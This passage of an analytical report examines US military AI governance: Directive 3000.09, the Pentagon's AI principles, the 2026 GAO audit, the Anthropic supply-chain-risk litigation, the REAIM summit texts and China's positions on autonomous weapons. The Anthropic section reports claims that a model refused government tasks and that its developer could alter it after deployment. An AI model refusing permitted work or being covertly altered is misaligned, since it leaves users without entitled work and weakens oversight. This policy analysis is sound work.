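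5. *What follows a breach?* The directive has no penalties of its own. Officials can refuse to approve a weapon, and a soldier who disobeys the directive can face discipline as for any other order. It offers victims no compensation and no way to complain.

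## The Pentagon's AI principles, the 2026 audit and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI cover software that ranks buildings for an analyst, which Directive 3000.09 does not. The Secretary of Defense adopted the principles in February 2020. *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense, 2021), a memo of 26 May, reaffirmed them for all the department's AI "of any scale", from weapons to office software.

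This wider scope matters for systems such as Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017. Maven's software identifies objects in images and video and points analysts to anything unusual.

### Five principles and six tenets

The first principle, "Responsible", requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. It covers the engineer who trains a model, the official who buys it and the officer who acts on its output, but does not specify how they share responsibility. If software mislabels a shelter as a weapons store and an officer approves the strike, the engineer, the buyer, the analyst and the officer all "remain responsible", and each can blame the others. Neither the principle nor the directive defines "appropriate".

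Three of the other principles are more specific:

- *Traceable*: the relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation must be open to audit.
- *Reliable*: each AI capability must have well-defined uses, and the department must test it within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- *Governable*: people must be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

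The remaining principle, "Equitable", commits the department to minimising unintended bias.

Under the "traceable" principle, the analyst in Scharf and Bazzy's imagined strike would have known that the software judged buildings by size, heat and activity, and that a crowded shelter may resemble a weapons store in these ways. Under the "reliable" principle, somebody would have tested the software on busy neighbourhoods before anyone used it there.

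The 2021 memo also set out six "foundational tenets" for putting the principles into practice:

- *Governance*: set up oversight and accountability in each component (a service, command or agency) and across the department.
- *Warfighter trust*: train users, test systems and monitor them in real time.
- *Product and acquisition*: manage risk from design through purchase and use.
- *Requirements*: write responsible AI into the formal requirements that a new system must meet.
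- *Ecosystem*: work with industry, universities and allies, and promote international norms.
- *Workforce*: recruit and train people who can do all this.

The 2021 memo is worded like an order (the department "will implement" responsible AI in line with the tenets), but in practice it has less force. Alissa Czyz, who directed a 2026 audit of the programme, told the American broadcaster NPR that the memo is "not a department instruction" (a formal standing policy) but something the department has signalled that its staff should carry out (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The directive lets senior officials refuse to approve an autonomous weapon, but the memo gives nobody a similar power over targeting software.

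It required a plan, with the final version due within 150 days, by late October 2021. The department issued the plan in 2022, with 64 "lines of effort" divided among its offices.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, published the audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October 2026. It draws on the department's records and a survey of ten components, each of which answered questions about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the components as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies, two of which do intelligence work. The projects included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

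All ten components had taken at least one step towards the governance tenet. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, but only seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities.

The answers about the projects themselves were more mixed. Four officials said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets, which is a serious gap because contractors build what the requirements specify. Seven said that the system's outputs would be monitored continuously after deployment, and three did not know. Czyz told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty.

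Six officials said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs had not. Any tool that recognises targets will sometimes be wrong, so an office that has found no risk may not have looked hard enough.

Some components described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said that tools for responsible AI were not available in its classified environment. The Air Force said that it could not learn enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models. If the Air Force cannot get this information, its officers can hardly have the understanding that the "traceable" principle requires.

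GAO calls its survey "nongeneralizable", meaning that it cannot show how common these problems are. Officials had counted 378 AI projects across the department by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, so GAO's ten are less than 3 per cent of the total. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, four failures would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 74 per cent for the true failure rate. The officials surveyed were also describing their own projects, and a written requirement is not evidence that an analyst checks what the software proposes.

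However, a few cases are enough to disprove a claim that the department always follows its principles. Four years after the memo, officials responding for four of the ten projects said those projects still had no requirements that matched its tenets. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so its results don't reflect the faster timetable that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026.

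GAO's department-wide findings do not depend on the ten projects. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete in April 2026. The count weights minor and major tasks equally. One of the first efforts the components completed was appointing people to lead the work on responsible AI, which is far easier than building a way to test a targeting model.

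The central team was also understaffed. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for responsible AI, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. The team belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. In August 2025 the department had put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of the CDAO, whose chief had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary.

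A working council meant to bring the components together to solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. The lapse began before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, so his administration's emphasis on speed cannot fully explain it. Four components told GAO that during the lapse they had run into difficulties that collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning from other components' practices while it built its own governance system.

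GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter setting out its members' roles and how often it meets, and that the CDAO deal with the staff shortage. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, a practical reason for the charter is that components interpret the guidance on responsible AI differently, and the department will struggle to settle such differences quickly if the council lapses again.

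The department accepted both recommendations in an email. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but eight days is too short a time to judge. A better reason for doubt is that the officials themselves expect the posts to stay empty.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth gave "responsible AI" a different meaning in a memo of 9 January 2026. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) says that the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, must not use models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. It must also use models free from suppliers' policies that may limit lawful military applications.

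Neither condition concerns what an officer must know or do before an attack, and the memo never mentions human judgment over the use of force. It does not revoke the 2020 principles, but it orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo's directives.

The memo sets up seven leading projects, each under a "single accountable" leader. It requires monthly reports on how quickly the projects put AI into use, but no similar reports on errors. One project, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it.

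Hegseth argued that military AI is a race, and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a system may not behave as its makers and users intend. He may well be right about a tool that drafts supply orders, since somebody can correct a mistake the next day. His argument is weaker for a tool that recommends targets, but the memo does not distinguish between the two.

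Two of its measures could make it harder for a commander to understand such a tool. The first is a timetable for deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Operators learn from experience where a model tends to fail, and some of that knowledge becomes useless when a new model replaces the old one. Thirty days also leaves little time for the testing required under the "reliable" principle.

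The second is a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive requirements that do not come from statute. The memo lists testing and certification among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate. The 2020 principles, the 2021 tenets and Directive 3000.09 are internal policy, not statute. The memo does not say whether the board may waive them, but it does not exempt them. The under secretary for research and engineering, who now oversees the CDAO and its small responsible-AI team, also sets up the board.

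### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth's memo gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The language is meant to stop suppliers from forbidding lawful uses.

The law's prohibitions determine how much such a clause permits. The law of war applies to every attack, but no American statute yet sets a required level of human judgment for autonomous weapons. The directive sets one, but the department can rewrite it. A supplier that wanted a firm minimum would therefore have to negotiate one in its contract.

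Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused. In March 2026 the government declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the designation meant the government could prohibit its contractors and their subcontractors from using Anthropic's products.

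The government holds that operators and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. There is a good democratic argument for this, since voters can remove a government and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither chose Anthropic's executives. A supplier with a veto might also interpret a limit differently from the armed forces during an operation. Disputes over a ban on "autonomous weapons" would be likely, because under the directive the same missile can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how its crew uses it.

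One argument for letting Anthropic limit how its model is used is that a developer has usually studied its model's failures more closely than the buyer has. The Air Force's complaint to GAO suggests that buyers may not be told what the developer knows. If a model is unreliable, holding a commander responsible afterwards does not make it safe to use. A company may also refuse to sell its product for a purpose it objects to, and in its court filings Anthropic has concentrated on the danger of punishing such refusals. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that American companies could face punishment for rejecting Pentagon demands.

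The case for leaving the limit to elected politicians depends on the reason for it. If a model is too unreliable to select targets, a ban on that use resembles a manufacturer's warning that a missile does not work in heavy rain. The warning helps the commander decide responsibly, and it can lapse when the product improves. Better engineering would not resolve the objection that no machine should ever choose whom to kill, or that the state should not watch its citizens in bulk. The case for leaving those decisions to elected politicians is stronger, provided that they actually make them. Congress has not yet done so for autonomous weapons, and the presidential memorandum of June 2026 forbids only surveillance that is unauthorised or unlawful.

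The "any lawful use" policy also applies to Anthropic's competitors. It doesn't specify which officer is responsible for an attack or require anyone to check a target. Contracts could support human responsibility without restricting any use, for instance by requiring suppliers to disclose error rates and the conditions in which a model performs badly. The January memo requires suppliers to provide documentation, but only enough for another company to connect to the system or replace parts of it.

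### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled for the company on the first. It found that the designation did not meet the statute's terms and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. It rejected Anthropic's argument that the law required a finding of malice, and its free speech and due process claims. The California ruling in Anthropic's favor concerned a different statute, so it does not overturn this decision.

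The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic's software was "subject to manipulation" by the company, although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter ClaudeGov, the version of its model for government customers, after deployment. The majority found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited times when the model had supposedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

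This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the idea that responsibility for an AI tool rests only with its users. If a developer can shape a model's behaviour enough to endanger national security, a commander who relies on any company's model depends on choices he did not make and may be unable to inspect. Andreas Matthias raised a similar concern about machines that nobody fully controls. The commander still has a legal duty to verify the target, but he needs the developer's help to know how much verification is enough.

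Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. The government opposed the request on 18 November. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports the government's view that the case raises no broadly significant legal question.

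Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The dispute is about when the government may exclude a supplier, so a victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to accept the company's limits or to have a person approve each attack.

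### The five questions

1. *Who is answerable?* The principles make "DoD personnel" responsible, which is hardly more precise than "humans". Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, said at a hearing in May 2025 that the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". GAO had earlier recommended that the department define which organisations handle which parts of its work on AI, and that recommendation was still open in May 2026.

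2. *What must that person do before the use of force?* Personnel must use appropriate judgment and care, and they must understand the system well enough for their role. The principles also require testing. They do not require anyone to approve each attack or to check a proposed target against an independent source.

3. *Whom does the commitment bind?* The principles apply to the whole department and to all its AI, including the targeting software that the directive leaves out. They have no approval procedure like the directive's, however, and the January memo puts them under pressure. An "any lawful use" clause restricts the supplier and adds no duty for the armed forces.

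4. *Who checks?* GAO stands outside the department, which makes it more independent than anyone who reviews weapons under the directive. But its audit took about two years, and it can only recommend changes. Inside the department, the working council includes representatives of the inspector general and the director of operational testing, but it is a forum for coordination and has no charter.

5. *What follows a breach?* The 2021 memo sets no penalty for ignoring the principles or the tenets. GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out its earlier recommendations, and in September three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote of their concern that adoption was taking priority over governance. The government has meanwhile imposed a severe penalty on a supplier, after that supplier asked for tighter limits than the law requires.

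## The US-led declaration of 2023 and the summits on military AI

Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's AI principles bind only the American defence department. On 16 February 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon reissued the directive, the State Department presented a declaration inviting other governments to make similar promises. It did so in The Hague at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), organised by the Netherlands and South Korea. That summit and the later ones in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026 each produced a separate text. The American declaration and the three summit texts are all political commitments.

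### What the declaration asks of armed forces

The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (final version, November 2023) commits states to keep their military use of AI accountable, including by using it "within a responsible human chain of command and control". This rules out blaming the software, but the declaration does not name a rank or specify which decisions people in the chain must make themselves.

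Ten measures follow, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan publishes in full. These bear most directly on an attack:

- *Senior oversight.* Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons.
- *Training.* People who use AI, or approve its use, should understand its limits well enough to make judgments in context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.
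- *Testing.* Each system should have well-defined uses, and the armed forces should test it within those uses for as long as it is in service. If it keeps learning, they should make sure that its safety features still work.
- *Disengagement.* States should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The remaining measures deal with legal review, bias, auditable records and "appropriate care".

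Much of this is American policy in a form that other states can sign. In a commentary with the same title as the declaration, Steene and Jenks (2023) trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's "Equitable" principle and cite the directive's two senior reviews as an example of oversight. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped to develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks advises the US Army on the law of war.

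The declaration covers all military AI, from weapons and decision-support systems to payroll software. It would therefore apply to the targeting software that the directive probably leaves out, and analysts who use such software should be trained in when to distrust it.

The commentary also describes the declaration's limits. Senior officials have to oversee development and deployment, but not use. A state's own defence staff must be able to audit how it built a system, but outsiders need not be able to. Endorsing states promise to carry out the measures and to release "appropriate information" about how they do so, but each government decides what is appropriate.

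### What changed between February and November

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve practices in the first version of the declaration. One called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The November text does not include this practice.

A smaller cut matters more for ordinary air strikes. The February version called for personnel to exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment", but the November version kept only "appropriate care". The State Department had removed the central standard of the Pentagon's directive, so the commitment it offered other governments was weaker than the rule for American forces. The measure on training still mentions "context-informed judgments", but as something training should make possible.

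Three other provisions became weaker or disappeared:

- States were to design every system so that people could disengage it. This ability is now one example of a suitable safeguard.
- States were to publish their principles for military AI. They now have to adopt the declaration's principles, announce that they have endorsed it and release "appropriate" information.
- States were to discuss how to apply the practices to exports of military AI. The final text does not mention exports.

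The revision also made some improvements, adding a reference to automation bias and a request that states consider using AI to protect civilians better.

Steene and Jenks do not explain the cuts. The timing suggests that the State Department gave up content to gain support. The department had not announced any endorsing states by the end of October 2023, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. But governments may have waited for the final text, and the United States did not abandon the nuclear clause, since it endorsed nearly the same words in Seoul ten months later.

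### Who joined, and whether Washington still takes part

The State Department's list of 13 November 2023 names 45 states besides the United States. Most of the large American allies are on it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia. China, Russia, India and Israel are not. Later official figures give the number of states without naming them. There were 54 in March 2024, and Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks put the total at "close to 60" in October 2024 (DefenseScoop 2024). The Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) says that China, Russia and Israel had still not joined in September 2024, and The Blaze reported earlier that year that India had not joined either.

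Analysts told Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post in November 2023 that China was more interested in multilateral talks than in agreeing to limit its military options. Beijing did not give this reason itself. To join the declaration, China would also have had to endorse a text that Pentagon officials had helped write.

The endorsing states first met in March 2024. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 161 participants from 60 countries. The states planned three working groups, which Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States would chair.

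The Trump administration appears neither to have withdrawn from the declaration nor to have publicly reaffirmed it. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, a February 2026 article by Horowitz and Kahn for the Council on Foreign Relations, provides the best evidence on the working groups. It describes helping states build their capacity as work "previously done" under the declaration, and suggests that the summits take over some of it. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, follows the subject closely, so the past tense probably means that the groups have stopped meeting, but the article is not an official statement. A White House fact sheet of June 2026 lists "leading in international AI diplomacy" among the pillars of Trump's AI policy, but this may not refer to the declaration.

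### The Hague and Seoul

In REAIM's *Call to Action* (2023), the text of the Hague summit, governments promised to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions made with military AI. The text also calls for human oversight that takes account of people's limited time and capacities. These limits matter when, for example, a commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike, but the governments did not agree on how much time the commander should have.

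According to the article in the American Journal of International Law, 57 governments endorsed the Hague text, including the United States and China. Some later news reports omit China, but *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, also records its endorsement. Bonnie Jenkins, then an under secretary of state, described the American approach at the summit as "responsible speed", meaning that the armed forces should adopt AI quickly but safely and lawfully. The Hague text suited that approach because it warns of both the military disadvantage of adopting AI too late and the harm of adopting it too early.

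The Seoul summit in September 2024 went further. REAIM's *Blueprint for Action* (2024) states that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines". It says that people should be able to understand, explain and trace what a system produces, and that there should be "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgment and control over the use of force. It singles out decision-support systems for combat for particular attention. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) reports that 61 states supported the blueprint.

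The United States endorsed the blueprint, but China did not. Ma Shengkun, who led the Chinese delegation, told the summit that all countries, especially the major powers, should be "prudent and responsible" with military AI and respect one another's security concerns. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) reports that speech and a foreign ministry spokesperson's list of Chinese principles, but mentions no objection to anything in the blueprint. Fox News (2024) reported that the spokesperson did not explain China's decision when journalists pressed her about the summit.

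### A Coruña

The third summit took place on 4 and 5 February 2026. The governments that endorsed REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) agreed that states and individuals, not machines and algorithms, bear legal and ethical responsibility, and that they remain accountable for what they do and fail to do. For example, an officer could be at fault for never asking how a model had found its target. They also agreed that decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgment, and that the human role in a decision should depend on the context, including the operator's training and fatigue.

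The most useful provisions concern what happens after a strike, including audit trails, incident reports, digital forensics and clear procedures for investigations. As with the Senate's draft defence bill, such records would help investigators trace a model's error. But the wording is cautious, and states are invited to "encourage" clear chains of command and to "consider" forensics.

News reports from the summit said that 35 of the 85 states attending had signed the declaration. Others joined later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine. The number of states endorsing has therefore fallen by about a quarter since Seoul; on the first count, it had fallen by almost half. But the declaration is the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China has endorsed.

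| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China | Russia | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led declaration (2023) | 46 on the November 2023 list; close to 60 by October 2024 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The Hague (2023) | 57 | Yes | Yes | Not invited | No | No |
| Seoul (2024) | 61 | Yes | No | Excluded | No | No |
| A Coruña (2026) | 45 | No | No | No | No | No |

According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), the organisers excluded Russia from the Seoul summit because of its invasion of Ukraine, but The Japan Times (2024) lists Russia among the participants that refused to sign. India and Israel attended but declined to sign.

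*Artificial Urgency* (Just Security, 2026) notes that no government has officially explained its decision on the A Coruña text. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly, as Waldersee reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). In the same report, Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

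The State Department had itself proposed training, rigorous testing and auditable records in 2023, so discomfort with concrete measures cannot fully explain the American decision not to endorse the summit's text. But Hegseth's January memo, issued less than four weeks before the summit, had treated testing and certification as possible obstacles to adopting AI. Endorsing a text that promotes more testing would have been hard to reconcile with that memo. The administration had also voted against a UN resolution on military AI two months earlier, so its absence was part of a wider retreat from such agreements.

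### Shared practice or empty promises

Supporters see the texts as the beginning of an established practice. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the American declaration a blueprint for a growing consensus, while accepting that it is neither a treaty nor a detailed set of rules. The Carnegie Council article adds that in drone warfare, policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may have restrained armed forces more effectively than law. Officers do consult rules of engagement more often than treaties, but those rules are orders, and the declaration would have this effect only if governments turned it into orders too.

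An official of Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the February declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine the treaty effort. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports a milder concern, recorded by the UN Secretary-General, that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the work and weaken more inclusive talks. There is some reason to doubt this, since the Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits, also sponsored the UN's resolutions on military AI, and RSIS regards the two efforts as complementary.

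A better criticism is that endorsing the declaration requires so little of a country. Libya is on the State Department's list of endorsing states, and an endorsement does not show that a country has trained any officers or tested any software. An earlier RSIS commentary, *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), argued that the Seoul text would achieve nothing unless countries committed resources to it.

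The American record supports that view. Almost two years after the United States promised to implement the declaration, the GAO's survey found that some Pentagon projects had no requirements matching the department's tenets for responsible AI. Those tenets overlap heavily with the declaration on training and testing. The United States wrote the promises and has carried them out unevenly, so it would be rash to assume that other states have done better.

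The declaration may matter more to smaller armed forces with no AI policy of their own. A ministry writing its first rules can copy the ten measures, and the working groups were meant to help with that. A training course or test procedure that a state adopted because of the declaration would be evidence of success. Attendance figures for a plenary meeting do not show whether any state has done this.

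Which states most need to take part depends on what the texts are for. The texts can't restrain an arms race between the United States and China if neither takes part. Israel, which has used AI to find targets in Gaza, has endorsed none of them, but Ukraine endorsed the A Coruña text while at war. Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to continue the summits because those countries' armed forces also need to learn how to use AI safely, whatever the United States and China do. This is sensible for those countries, but it would do little to slow the larger powers.

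### What a missing signature proves

The United States did not endorse the A Coruña text, but its directive on autonomous weapons, AI principles and presidential memorandum require much of what the text recommends. The missing endorsement is not evidence that American commanders are not responsible for their attacks. The same caution should apply to China, which did not endorse the Seoul text.

China had already accepted the core of the Seoul text. In 2019 the states in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, including China, Russia, India, Israel and the United States, agreed by consensus that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". China's refusal to endorse the Seoul text therefore does not show that it rejects this principle. It may have objected to another clause, to the forum, or to endorsing a text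 alongside the United States and its allies.

Because China declined the Seoul text, other governments cannot hold it to the provisions on understanding and tracing a system's output, or ask how it is carrying them out. China signed the vaguest of the three summit texts and declined the two more detailed ones. This pattern suggests that it wants to keep its freedom of action, and the American record since 2025 suggests the same of the United States.

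A state's signature is also weak evidence of good conduct. Finding out what a state requires of its officers means reading its own rules and, where possible, observing how its forces behave.

### The five questions

1. *Who is answerable?* Under the American declaration it is a "responsible human chain of command", and under the Hague and Seoul texts simply "humans". The A Coruña text is the most precise, because it makes both states and individuals responsible and encourages clear chains of command. None of the four names a post, as the Pentagon's directive does for the approval of weapons.

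2. *What must that person do before the use of force?* The declaration calls for appropriate care and enough training to understand the system. At A Coruña, states agreed that software should not replace human judgment. No text requires a person to approve each attack or to check a target against an independent source.

3. *Whom does the commitment bind?* It binds nobody in law. Politically, the United States has endorsed the declaration and the first two summit texts, and China only the first summit text. All four are broader than the directive, since they cover targeting software as well as weapons.

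4. *Who checks?* Each state checks itself. Under the declaration, governments release whatever information on implementation they consider appropriate, and under the A Coruña text they share it "where consistent with national security". No inspector or court has a role.

5. *What follows a breach?* None of the texts sets a penalty or a procedure for complaints. Other governments can criticise a state that breaks its word, but they would first have to learn of the breach, and a state that loses interest can stop attending meetings without formally withdrawing.

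## China's published positions and what is known of its military practice

China has explained its policy on military AI mainly in papers and speeches for other governments. These contain firm language about human control. It is much harder to find out whether Chinese officers work under rules that put it into effect, because the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes far less about its procedures than the Pentagon does.

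### The position paper of 2021

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) is the fullest official account. China submitted it that December to a conference of the states that have joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty under which governments also discuss autonomous weapons. Much of it concerns relations between states, such as avoiding miscalculation and helping developing countries. These demands bear most directly on an attack:

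- *Control.* "Relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, and countries must make efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time.
- *Responsibility.* Countries need to regard "human as the final subject of responsibility".
- *Accountability.* Countries need to establish an accountability mechanism for AI and train operators.

The demand about suspension is the most specific and, read literally, is stricter than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which permits "fire and forget" missiles that a crew may be unable to call back. Senator Gallego (2026) says the directive's procedures ensure that weapons allow for termination, but a weapon can meet that rule by breaking off an attack on its own.

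The Chinese wording requires only "efforts", which leaves room for such missiles, and Chinese engineers have wanted to build them. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, a Brookings Institution study (Kania, 2020), quotes a senior designer at a state-owned missile company who expected future cruise missiles to have a very high level of AI and to let commanders either control them in real time or fire and forget. The designer spoke before China submitted the position paper, so the remark is not evidence that anyone has ignored the paper.

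China repeated the phrase "final subject of responsibility", an awkward translation, in a 2025 submission to the UN. China's own Chinese text uses *zeren zhuti*, an ordinary term for whoever bears a responsibility, and *renlei*, meaning humankind. The phrase rules out blaming a machine, but it does not specify whether the commander, operator or engineer is responsible. The word "final" also leaves open whether a person must choose the target, since a general could bear final responsibility for a drone strike even if a machine chose it.

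The demands also differ in scope. The demands for control and suspension apply to weapon systems, so they do not clearly cover software that mislabels a shelter as a weapons store and passes the label to an analyst. The demand for accountability refers to AI in general and would cover that software. China did not explain who would investigate a strike based on such a label or what penalty could follow.

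### What "countries need to" do

Most of the position paper's demands begin with what "countries need to" do. In none of them does China undertake to do something itself.

A state can bind itself in law by a public statement. The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France had done so by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the French statements concerned France's own conduct and left little doubt about what France would do. An appeal to all countries to "enhance self-restraint" is much less specific about what the state making it will do.

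The paper is therefore a political commitment at most. China could hardly argue that "countries" excludes itself, so other governments can fairly cite the paper against it. But they would struggle to show a breach, because China has not defined how much control is enough. In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' submission to the UN, China urged all countries to improve their own laws and regulations "based on their national conditions" but described none of its own.

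China does have binding obligations under Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not joined. Article 36 requires China to review whether new weapons are lawful. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako observes that China reveals very little about these reviews, and that other major powers are similarly secretive. Outsiders cannot tell whether a legal review has ever led the PLA to change or abandon an AI weapon.

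### Five traits of an unacceptable weapon

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which a treaty could prohibit, and acceptable ones, which each country would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five basic characteristics:

1. *Lethality.* It carries enough explosive, or some other sufficient means, to kill.
2. *Autonomy.* No human intervenes in or controls the weapon at any point while it carries out its task.
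3. *Impossibility of termination.* Once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. *Indiscriminate killing.* It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. *Evolution.* It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China proposed a ban on systems "with all of the five characteristics". Suppose an army buys a small drone that searches a district, uses a camera to pick out people carrying rifles, and dives on them. An operator marks the district on a map and launches the drone but does not approve its targets. The operator can recall the drone, and its software does not change after delivery.

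The ban would not cover this drone, even though it chooses whom to kill. Its recall button makes termination possible, its camera looks for a particular kind of target, and its software does not learn. Any one of these features would be enough to exempt it. If the drone mistook a farmer's hoe for a rifle, they would protect him only if the operator happened to be watching and pressed the button in time, and an operator with twenty such drones in the air probably would not.

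The ban would also not cover a worse drone that had no recall button and attacked every person it detected. This drone would have the first four traits, but its fixed software would exclude it from the ban. The law of war already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, which includes this drone and every other weapon with the fourth trait. The proposed treaty would therefore prohibit nothing that is lawful today.

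Kania examined an almost identical list that China presented in 2018 and pointed out that no armed force seemed interested in a weapon its own operators could not stop. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, also read the 2022 traits as a single set.

China wrote in the working paper that the characteristics should include "but not limited to" the five. This phrase might support a wider ban if it means that other kinds of weapon may qualify. It could equally mean that a weapon needs further traits on top of the five, which would make the ban even narrower. Mako reports that China's cumulative test did not change in the 2025 talks.

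China's conditions for acceptable weapons, as written, would protect people better. These weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, allow people to suspend them at any time, and comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. But a government could approve the rifle-hunting drone by counting its recall button as human control. The operator would then be "on the loop", able to intervene but not required to approve each attack. Mako thinks China's wording fits this arrangement better than one with a human in the loop.

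If the enemy jammed the drone's radio link, nobody could suspend it, so it would no longer meet China's conditions for an acceptable weapon. It would not count as unacceptable either, because it would still lack some of the five traits required for that category. China did not explain what should happen to weapons that fit neither category.

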